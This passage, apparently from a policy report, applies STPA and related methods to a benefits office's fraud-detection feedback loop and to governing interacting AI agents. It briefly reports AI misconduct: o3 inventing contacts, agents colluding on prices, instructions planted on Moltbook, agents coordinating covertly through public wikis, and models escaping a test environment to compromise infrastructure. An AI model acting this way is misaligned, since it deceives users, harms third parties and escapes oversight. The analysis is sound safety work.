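Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. A part may have broken, or working parts may have interacted badly. If every airline chose its own arrival times, for example, too many aircraft might reach Heathrow at 5 pm, even if every aircraft and pilot performed perfectly. Air traffic controllers prevent this by giving pilots instructions and watching where the aircraft go.

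A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It influences a process through control actions and receives feedback on the results. It also has a process model, its picture of the current situation. If that model is wrong, even a working controller can be dangerous, as when the lander's software registered a landing in mid-air.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this account into four steps:

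1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause them.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The benefits office might choose two losses: eligible people go without money (L1), and public money goes to fraudsters (L2).

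A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. The distinction helps analysts concentrate on what designers can influence. Engineers at a nuclear power station can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot choose the direction of the wind. Similarly, the office cannot ensure that applicants have savings to live on during an appeal, but it can try not to refuse them wrongly. Its hazards might be:

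- H1: the system refuses people who qualify (L1)
- H2: the system approves false claims (L2)
- H3: the agencies' records show truthful applicants as fraudsters (L1)

Analysts reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the system must not refuse people who qualify". They can also add a fallback, such as "if the system does refuse someone who qualifies, somebody must notice and restore the benefit before that person runs out of money".

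For the control structure, suppose the two agencies do the analysis together:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office managers | Eligibility agent | Set the weight of a flag, suspend the use of flags | Numbers of flags, refusals and appeals |
| Eligibility agent | Benefit payments | Approve, refuse | None after the decision |
| Caseworkers | Benefit payments | Overturn a refusal on appeal | Evidence from the applicant |
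| Fraud agency managers | Fraud agent | Retrain it, change its sensitivity | Numbers of flags and refusals |
| Applicants | Their assistants | Request an application | Approval or refusal |

In a control structure diagram, control actions point down and feedback points up. The fraud agent's flags would be a sideways arrow, because the fraud agent has no authority over the eligibility agent. Leveson and Thomas warn that one component can trigger a response in another without controlling it. The applications and the refusals sent to the fraud agency are also sideways arrows.

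The fraud agency's managers decide what the detector learns from, but they see only that the office refused someone. The caseworkers find out which refusals were wrong, but that information never reaches the fraud agency. An analyst could notice this flaw from the table, before imagining any particular accident.

### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. For example, refusing applications is part of the eligibility agent's job, and a refusal is unsafe only if the applicant qualifies.

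| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Office managers do not suspend flags when flags no longer distinguish fraud from honest applications | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The eligibility agent refuses an applicant who qualifies | H1 |
| Wrongly given | Fraud agency managers retrain the detector on refusals that nobody has investigated | H1, H3 |
| Wrong time or order | Fraud agency managers retrain the detector before appeals have finished | H1, H3 |
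| Wrong duration | Office managers bring flags back before the fraud agency has corrected the detector | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Office managers keep flags suspended long after the correction | H2 |

The analyst turns each entry into a requirement by reversing it. For example, the fraud agency must keep refusals out of the training data until applicants have had time to appeal.

Even a perfectly accurate appeals process can be too slow to stop the growth in extra wrongful refusals. Suppose appeals take four months and the fraud agency retrains its detector every month. If each round of training multiplies the extra wrongful refusals by 1.5, as in the earlier calculation, 100 in the first month will have grown to 506 a month by the time the first appeals succeed.

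### From similar wording to mass refusals

In the last step, the analyst asks why a controller would take each unsafe action. It might have broken down or have bad decision rules. Its process model might also be wrong because feedback was false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterpreted correct feedback. Starting from the refusal of an applicant who qualifies, the analyst could trace this scenario:

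1. The eligibility agent refuses the applicant because it treats a flag as strong evidence of fraud.
2. The flag correctly indicates that the application resembles thousands of others, but the cause is now similar assistants, not organised fraud.
3. The eligibility agent gets no feedback on its decision, so it keeps treating flags in the same way.
4. Office managers see flags and refusals rise together. They conclude that fraud is increasing and keep using the flags.
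5. Fraud agency managers take the refusals as confirmed fraud and retrain the detector on them.
6. The detector flags more applications with similar wording, and the eligibility agent refuses more people.

The scenario also suggests where to intervene. The office could send the results of appeals to the fraud agency, which would correct the mistaken belief at step 5. At step 4, managers could tell a rise in fraud from a rise in similarly worded applications by measuring the share of flagged applications that caseworkers approve without seeing the flags.

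Step 2 is easier to write when one already knows the answer. An analyst would not learn from STPA that assistants will converge, but using it does lead to the question of when a flag could be correct but misleading. This could happen without AI, for example if a charity published a model application that hundreds of people copied. An analyst who thought of that case would arrive at much the same remedies without having foreseen assistants that learn.

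The office would have recorded the flags and refusals as data flows on the DPIA, but the form would not have required anyone to record what each agency concluded from them or what information it lacked. The Canadian AIA score was 98 whether or not applicants used assistants. STPA cannot replace either form because it produces no score and does not determine whether the office may lawfully use the data. But the office could do an STPA first and enter the results in the DPIA template.

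### Trials on AI systems

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. The published trials on AI are more modest.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product, drawing on interviews with eight developers and evaluators and workshops with 15 artists. For training data preparation, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods showed that a filter for foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters.

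Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, which most organisations could spare. The researchers compared the problems they identified with those already described in publications and the media, but did not check whether these problems occurred in a real product. They call the work a proof of concept and note that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The analysis found technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the original safety argument had not made explicit. But that argument was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

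Mylius also cites a trial at Google that comes closer to a test against real events. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google concluded that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the service's reliability, not harm from AI.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a model of a typical AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent built on a language model. One unsafe control action it identifies is a shutdown command given only after the agent has done damage. The command works, but it comes too late because a warning was delayed or staff took too long to approve the shutdown. A test of whether the command stops the agent would not reveal this delay.

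Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company from public documents and did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which could have affected what they considered. Using language models in this way also creates hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool that uses one and finds that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

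Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went further by turning the results into rules that software can enforce. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes moves a meeting because the user has booked a medical appointment at the same time, but its email to colleagues reveals the reason. Using steps adapted from STPA, they derived two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and all attendees must hear about a change promptly.

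They then built a formal model of the agent's tools and had a program search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. The result applies only to the model, since the researchers had not yet tested the rules on a working agent, and it depends on private information being labelled correctly. The approach would still suit the benefits office, because software outside the fraud agent could keep refusals out of the training data until an investigator confirmed them.

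All these trials concern systems within one organisation. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes. They state that their work does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or systems without a single controller. The benefits office's loop has both features.

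### Whether accidents are normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however thorough the hazard analysis. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot see or expect. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. In his view, small failures in such systems will eventually combine into a large one, and extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

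The Flash Crash fits this description well. The benefits office's loop is complex but much less tightly coupled, because a month passes between rounds of training. Even on Perrow's account, the agencies have time to stop it. They would lose that time if the fraud agent learned from every refusal immediately, so choosing the training schedule is a safety decision.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that had very few accidents despite doing dangerous work. They attributed this record to constant training, close attention to small errors, backup checks and a willingness to let the people nearest a problem act. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These high-reliability organisations show that complexity and tight coupling need not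 lead to frequent disasters. But their staff train together under one command, whereas the staff of the two agencies may never have met.

Leveson disagrees with both sides. She argues that the accidents Perrow considered inevitable often result from design flaws that engineers could have found and removed. She also argues that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. The rental cars' anti-theft devices were perfectly reliable, and making each part more dependable would not have helped the ferries.

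*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the idea that major disasters were unforeseeable. Some people working on the space shuttle *Challenger* knew its seals were weak before it exploded in 1986, but the organisation did not act on this knowledge. Boeing argued that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The two aircraft differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it relied on its agent's good record in a region where few applicants used assistants.

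Hindsight makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is. After a disaster, investigators can usually find someone who gave a warning, but nobody counts the warnings about disasters that never happened. Still, the argument fits the loop between the agencies, whose staff could recognise the danger by comparing what they already know.

### Variation in everyday work

STPA describes how a system should work, but safeguards can weaken gradually as people adapt to pressure. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) addresses this problem. An analyst describes each activity by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then considers how ordinary variation in several activities could combine.

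Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same AI developer. They described how managers might grant more exceptions to the access rules, engineers might remove alerts that had never caught anything, and reviewers might get more code to check but no more time. Each change is reasonable, but together they could let the same mistake past every safeguard.

At the benefits office, caseworkers with a backlog might spend ten minutes on an appeal instead of thirty and rely more on the original flag. The appeals process would still appear in the control structure, but its results would be less useful for correcting the fraud agent.

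FRAM has its own weaknesses. It works best when analysts can observe people at work, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do. It normally assumes that technology varies little, an assumption they had to drop for AI agents. It also does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

### Who can use the analysis

The scope of an STPA depends on who carries it out. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. If the office did the analysis alone and followed this advice, it would leave out the fraud agency and again treat the flags as an outside input. The table above includes the retraining only because the two agencies worked together.

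Darius and colleagues designed a graphical language, "Agentology", with one kind of diagram for the agents in a system and another for how their joint behaviour develops step by step. An assessor could probably use it to draw the applicants' assistants without first deciding who controls them. That would help with scope, but somebody would still have to act on the result.

STPA also requires knowledge of the control structure. Analysts can start with an incomplete description of it, but even a single company may struggle to describe its own. When Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies, one said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system. Others found it hard to decide where the system's boundary should be.

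However, a gap in the control structure lets the office ask precisely whether the agency trains the fraud agent on refusals, how often, and whether anyone checks the refusals first. The office does not need to know how the agent recognises fraud, so the agency could answer without helping fraudsters.

STPA produces possible scenarios without probabilities, so the office could not use it to predict whether wrongful refusals would double or rise a hundredfold. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. Two teams could work separately and compare their lists, which would expose some omissions but not those that both teams shared.

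The office could then use a simulation to estimate how serious each scenario might be. For the scenario above, it would vary how similar the applications are, how long appeals take and how often the fraud agent retrains. This takes much less computation than simulating every combination of agents, and it makes the lack of probabilities less of a problem.

Authority is the hardest limit to overcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers analyse how errors and feedback loops spread through a system of agents, and that deployers test the agents' joint behaviour even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. This is good advice for a company that assembles a group of agents, but in the benefits example it is unclear who should do the analysis and testing.

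The office cannot direct the assistants, but it can still design its own process so that similar wording alone never leads to a refusal. It would then have to decide how much organised fraud it could accept.

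## Assessing the shared environment

Assessing its own system does not let the benefits office direct the applicants' assistants. Somebody could instead assess the environment where the agents interact, such as a marketplace, a data exchange between agencies or the open internet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, provides a framework for working out who could do this. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

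### Three tiers

The framework sorts systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before:

| Tier | New risks | Who can act | Gaps that fall to no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Errors and mistaken agreement spread between agents | That organisation | Standard methods for testing whole systems, and a shared record of failures that companies discover internally |
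| Several organisations follow shared rules | Collusion, deceptive bargaining, harmful instructions passed between agents, exhausted resources, records that do not join up | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever sets the rules for the rest | A permanent place for joint tests, and identity systems that work across suppliers |
| Agents meet in an open environment | One party poses as many, or harmful instructions spread through shared tools | Each organisation can protect itself, but the rest takes collective action | Anyone with the standing to issue identities or shut agents down |

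AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, shows how a failure in the first tier can spread. In mid-2025, four agents built on different companies' models were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list. Because Sage ran the whole environment, it could step in, and it eventually banned o3.

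In the second tier, an organisation may not be able to undo what its agent has done. In an invented example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have helped, but only the marketplace could have introduced one.

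Harmful instructions can also spread from agent to agent in the second and third tiers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read. A company can limit what its own agent is able to do after reading such a post, but it cannot remove these posts from the network. In the third tier, harmful instructions can also spread through public tools that agents from unrelated companies use.

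An organisation chooses its tier by what it connects its agents to, but it can misjudge which tier it is in. A system built for human customers seems to belong to the first tier until the customers start using agents. The benefits office made this mistake when it assumed that only people would use its web form.

In mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, according to the framework's consultations with companies including online marketplaces, insurers and suppliers of agents. The main exception was programming, where one agent often hands parts of a task to others. Customer-service systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to another, but usually only one agent was active at a time.

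This evidence comes from a set of conversations rather than a survey, but it is a fair argument against imposing expensive new assessments on everyone now. It is a weaker argument for ignoring interaction, because agents can interact without anyone planning it. Different employees' agents already do so in shared documents and calendars, and consumers' agents are beginning to appear as customers.

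### Activities that nobody can list in advance

Conventional risk assessment requires an organisation to list a new activity's full scope before anyone approves it. This is possible for an agent that only reads payslips, but not for a general office assistant with access to email, a browser and a payment card. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, many agents never get beyond trials because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until they can list everything it might do, which also makes it less useful.

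As alternatives, the framework suggests approving each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or treating the agent like an apprentice and giving it more freedom as it builds up a good record. An organisation can't discipline an agent as it would an apprentice, though, so a person still has to answer for what the agent does.

Both ideas make sense for a single agent but are less useful for assessing how agents interact. A plan shows what an agent is about to do but doesn't show how other agents will respond. A good record may date from before applicants began using assistants.

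### Ten users of one river

Environmental assessors have faced a version of this problem for decades. Suppose ten farms and factories each apply to take 3% of a river's flow, and the fish need at least 80% of the water to survive. Each assessment is accurate and shows a small effect, so a regulator who considers them separately approves all ten. Together they take 30%, which leaves too little water for the fish.

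A cumulative assessment adds each project's effects to those of the others. The first six users take 18%, and a seventh would raise the total to 21%, so the regulator would refuse it. A strategic assessment starts earlier, with a plan for the whole river. The river authority could set a limit of 20% before anyone applied, then allow each of the ten users 2%.

From 1978, US rules required federal agencies to consider cumulative effects. The government dropped the requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022, and withdrew all the rules in 2025, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects. The ruling gives agencies considerable freedom to draw a narrow system boundary.

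EU law requires developers to describe how a project's effects combine with those of existing and approved projects. A separate directive from 2001 requires public authorities to assess many of their plans and programmes, including those for water, energy and land use. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed ways to speed up environmental assessments.

Project-level cumulative assessment has a poor record. Cooper and Sheate's 2002 review of 50 British environmental statements found that about half mentioned cumulative effects and fewer than one in five discussed them. Duinker and Greig argued in 2006 that Canadian practice was so weak that continuing it might do more harm than good, and they favoured assessment by region. A developer has little reason to study other people's projects and often cannot get the information needed to do so.

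Limits for a whole river have worked better, though not perfectly. In the 1990s, Australian governments capped the water that users could take from the Murray–Darling rivers at roughly what they would have used at 1993–94 levels of development. The cap largely stopped the growth in use but was too high to protect the rivers. An authority with power over the whole system could correct that mistake, and a 2012 plan called for cuts of 2,750 billion litres a year.

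AI agents can exhaust a shared resource in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture. Given neutral instructions, the models usually used up the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. If one organisation tells its own agents to take less, it leaves more for the others, so whoever runs the environment has to impose a quota on everyone.

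However, the river regulator only has to add up ten numbers, because the farms' pumps don't learn from one another. The fraud agent and the applicants' assistants change in response to each other's results, so an assessor who added up their separate effects would still miss the feedback between them.

### A test of fifty financial firms

In September 2022, falling prices for British government bonds left many pension funds needing cash. They raised it by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the fall. Each fund's plan to sell bonds in an emergency was reasonable on its own, but it depended on other funds not selling at the same time. The Bank has also tested how firms react to one another.

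In June 2023 the Bank of England launched its system-wide exploratory scenario with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. The Bank described an imaginary ten-day market shock and asked each firm how much cash it would need and what it would buy, sell or borrow. It combined the answers and worked out how the firms' actions would affect one another. It then gave the firms a revised scenario that included these effects and asked again.

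The results, published in November 2024, were partly reassuring. Pension funds had built up larger reserves since 2022, which made the government bond market more resilient. But some firms planned to borrow more than the banks were willing to lend them in a crisis. Many firms also planned to sell corporate bonds, and there were too few buyers for them all to sell at once. No firm could have discovered either problem from its own plan, because both came from mismatches between different firms' plans.

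The exercise relied on firms' predictions of what they would do under pressure, and it did not pass or fail individual firms. The Bank found it useful enough to begin a second one, on private equity and private credit, in December 2025.

### Joint tests of AI agents

A regulator could test AI agents in a similar way, but it could run the agents instead of relying on predictions. Suppose a data protection authority invents 10,000 truthful applicants. The suppliers' assistants write the applications, the fraud agency returns its flags, and the benefits office returns its decisions. Each organisation runs its own agent on its own computers.

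Suppose flags cause 100 wrongful refusals in the first round, or 1% of applicants. The authority might consider this tolerable. It then lets the agents learn from the results and repeats the exercise. With the multiplier of 1.5 from the earlier calculation, the second round produces 150 wrongful refusals. The authority needs this second round to see that the error rate is growing.

This design largely answers the objection about trade secrets, because participants exchange outputs and keep their models private. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a similar example from banking, a 2025 trial organised by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. A competitor might still infer something from an agent's outputs, so the organiser should limit who sees them.

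Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle when the agents set prices. If rival shops tested their programs together, they would learn how each other's programs respond to a price cut, which could help them collude. The programs might also learn to collude during the test, as the programs studied by Calvano and colleagues did when paired with new partners. A competition authority or another neutral body should therefore run the test, give the firms only combined results, and delete whatever the programs learned.

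Joint tests are also slow and expensive to organise. The Bank's exercise took about 17 months, during which an AI supplier might replace its model several times. The first test of a group of agents would probably take months too, because participants would have to agree on a scenario and connect their systems. Later tests could be much quicker, since the organiser could rerun the same scenario whenever somebody changed a model.

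Getting suppliers to take part is harder. The Bank supervises many of the firms it tested, but a data protection authority has no obvious power to make every assistant supplier join an experiment. If participation is voluntary, the suppliers with the most to hide can decline. Stand-ins can replace the missing agents, but they introduce the same uncertainty as a simulation.

### Assessment by the platform

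A marketplace operator can require joint tests before admitting agents, and can monitor every participant once the agents are in use. Amazon, for instance, could see both booksellers' prices and could have stopped the price increases without knowing either program's rule.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that platforms monitor patterns across all agents, such as prices that rise together, and slow or pause trading when they detect a problem. The thresholds that trigger these interventions should be secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. The platform also has to apply its safeguards to everyone, because collusion benefits the firms that would otherwise be responsible for preventing it.

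The EU's Digital Services Act is a legal precedent for assessing a whole platform. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their algorithms and from how people use them. The assessment must cover effects on fundamental rights, including consumer protection. The Commission could issue guidance explaining that these effects include harm from interactions between sellers' agents.

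But a platform may not want to find such harm. If it takes a 10% commission, it earns 1.60 per sale when the two shops in the price game charge 16, and about 1 when competition pushes the price down to 10. An outside auditor or a competition authority would therefore need access to the platform's data.

### Identifiers and shared logs

An agent identifier links an agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Payment companies already use a version of such identifiers. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let Australian cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made them.

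If each application to the benefits office included an identifier for the assistant it came from, the office could see whether most of the flagged applications came from the same three assistants, without needing to know how those assistants worked. But the fraud agent might learn to treat the identifier as a sign of fraud, which would make the loop worse, so the office should leave the identifier out of the data it sends to the agency.

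To trace what happened across several organisations, investigators also need compatible records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature proves that the organisation vouched for the record, but the record could still be false. A log of personal agents' actions would also contain a lot of personal data and might need its own DPIA.

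Even a perfect log may not reveal a single cause of harm. In the benefits case, it would show similar applications, flags, refusals and retraining, with no one step that explains the harm. The agencies could still use the log to see how these steps form a feedback loop and decide where to break it.

Identifiers are least reliable in open environments, where nobody can require agents to carry one and one party may register hundreds. Reputation scores have the same weakness, because agents can praise their own copies. Even when organisations want to cooperate, suppliers may adopt incompatible identity systems, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

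### Incident reports with several causes

If an assessment misses an interaction, reports from people who see its effects may reveal it. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
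- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 after a death, and 2 if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI incident or malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan. A fraud flag that leads to a wrongful refusal is very similar, so the fraud agent's provider might have to report it even though another agency made the decision. But the Commission would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant interference on a large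 scale, so the first few hundred refusals, which would give the earliest warning, might not qualify.

The causation test is also awkward for cumulative harm. If any one of the ten river users stopped, the others would still take 27% and the fish would still die. On a simple reading, none of the ten caused the harm. A lawyer could use the phrase "in its concrete form" to argue otherwise, but it is a weak basis for a reporting system. If ten suppliers' assistants contributed equally to the flags, each supplier could use the same defence.

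Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident. They want it to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and to cover harm that builds up over many events. They also want users, researchers and civil society groups to be able to report incidents confidentially. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

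The argument about causation is right, but two of the main examples, the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash, would not become reportable even if the Commission made these changes, because neither petrol pricing nor share trading is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The argument for outside reports is stronger. The Act already lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, but every organisation in the benefits loop might be following the rules, in which case there would be no breach to complain about.

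The Commission could easily fix part of the problem. A footnote in its draft quotes an OECD definition that covers harm from "one or more AI systems". The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD where possible, so it could state that providers must report when their systems cause harm together. The regulator would then have to combine the reports.

The Commission does not appear to have issued final guidance by December 2026, so the criticism is still unanswered. An answer is also less urgent now, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but those rules now apply to benefits systems from December 2027. If the office's agent is already on the market by then and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the office have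 until August 2030 to comply.

Hennis (2026) points out in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that a group of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis concludes that this fell below the Act's threshold because nobody suffered serious harm. If so, developers have no duty to report unexpected coordination among their agents until it causes serious harm.

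OpenAI did inform European regulators about a more serious case in July, when its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

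A lower threshold would produce more reports, many of them trivial. Regulators could limit the burden by accepting short reports of unplanned coordination between agents, even if the cause is unknown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests that organisations under shared rules agree to report incidents to one another. The benefits office could then warn the fraud agency as soon as caseworkers noticed that many flags were wrong.

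### The benefits office in each tier

The benefits office's agents belong to all three tiers, depending on which other agents they interact with:

| Question | The office's own payslip agents | The fraud agency, under a shared agreement | Applicants' assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The office can include every agent | The agreement can cover retraining as well as data exchange | Nobody has to assess the interaction as a whole |
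| Knowledge | Contracts can require suppliers to disclose changes | The agencies can share logs and explain what they train on | The office can measure similar wording but cannot see how the assistants learn |
| Prediction | The office can run the whole chain | Joint tests over several rounds can show the loop | Tests with stand-ins can show only what might happen |
| Authority | The office can change any agent | The agencies can agree to train only on confirmed fraud | The office controls only its web form and its decisions |

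The agreement between the agencies would probably bring the most improvement for the least effort. It needs no new technology, and a minister with power over both agencies could insist on it. It should name someone who can suspend the flags, because otherwise each agency might wait for the other to act.

The office could also open a separate channel for registered assistants, whose suppliers would agree to use identifiers, take part in joint tests and give notice of major changes. Suppliers might accept these terms in exchange for faster processing or a more reliable connection.

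But faster processing for registered assistants would disadvantage other applicants, so a reliable connection is the fairer incentive. The office must also keep accepting applications from people who use an unregistered assistant or none, since they have the same right to benefits. Some suppliers would therefore stay outside the agreement, and the office would still need to check a sample of flagged applications by hand.
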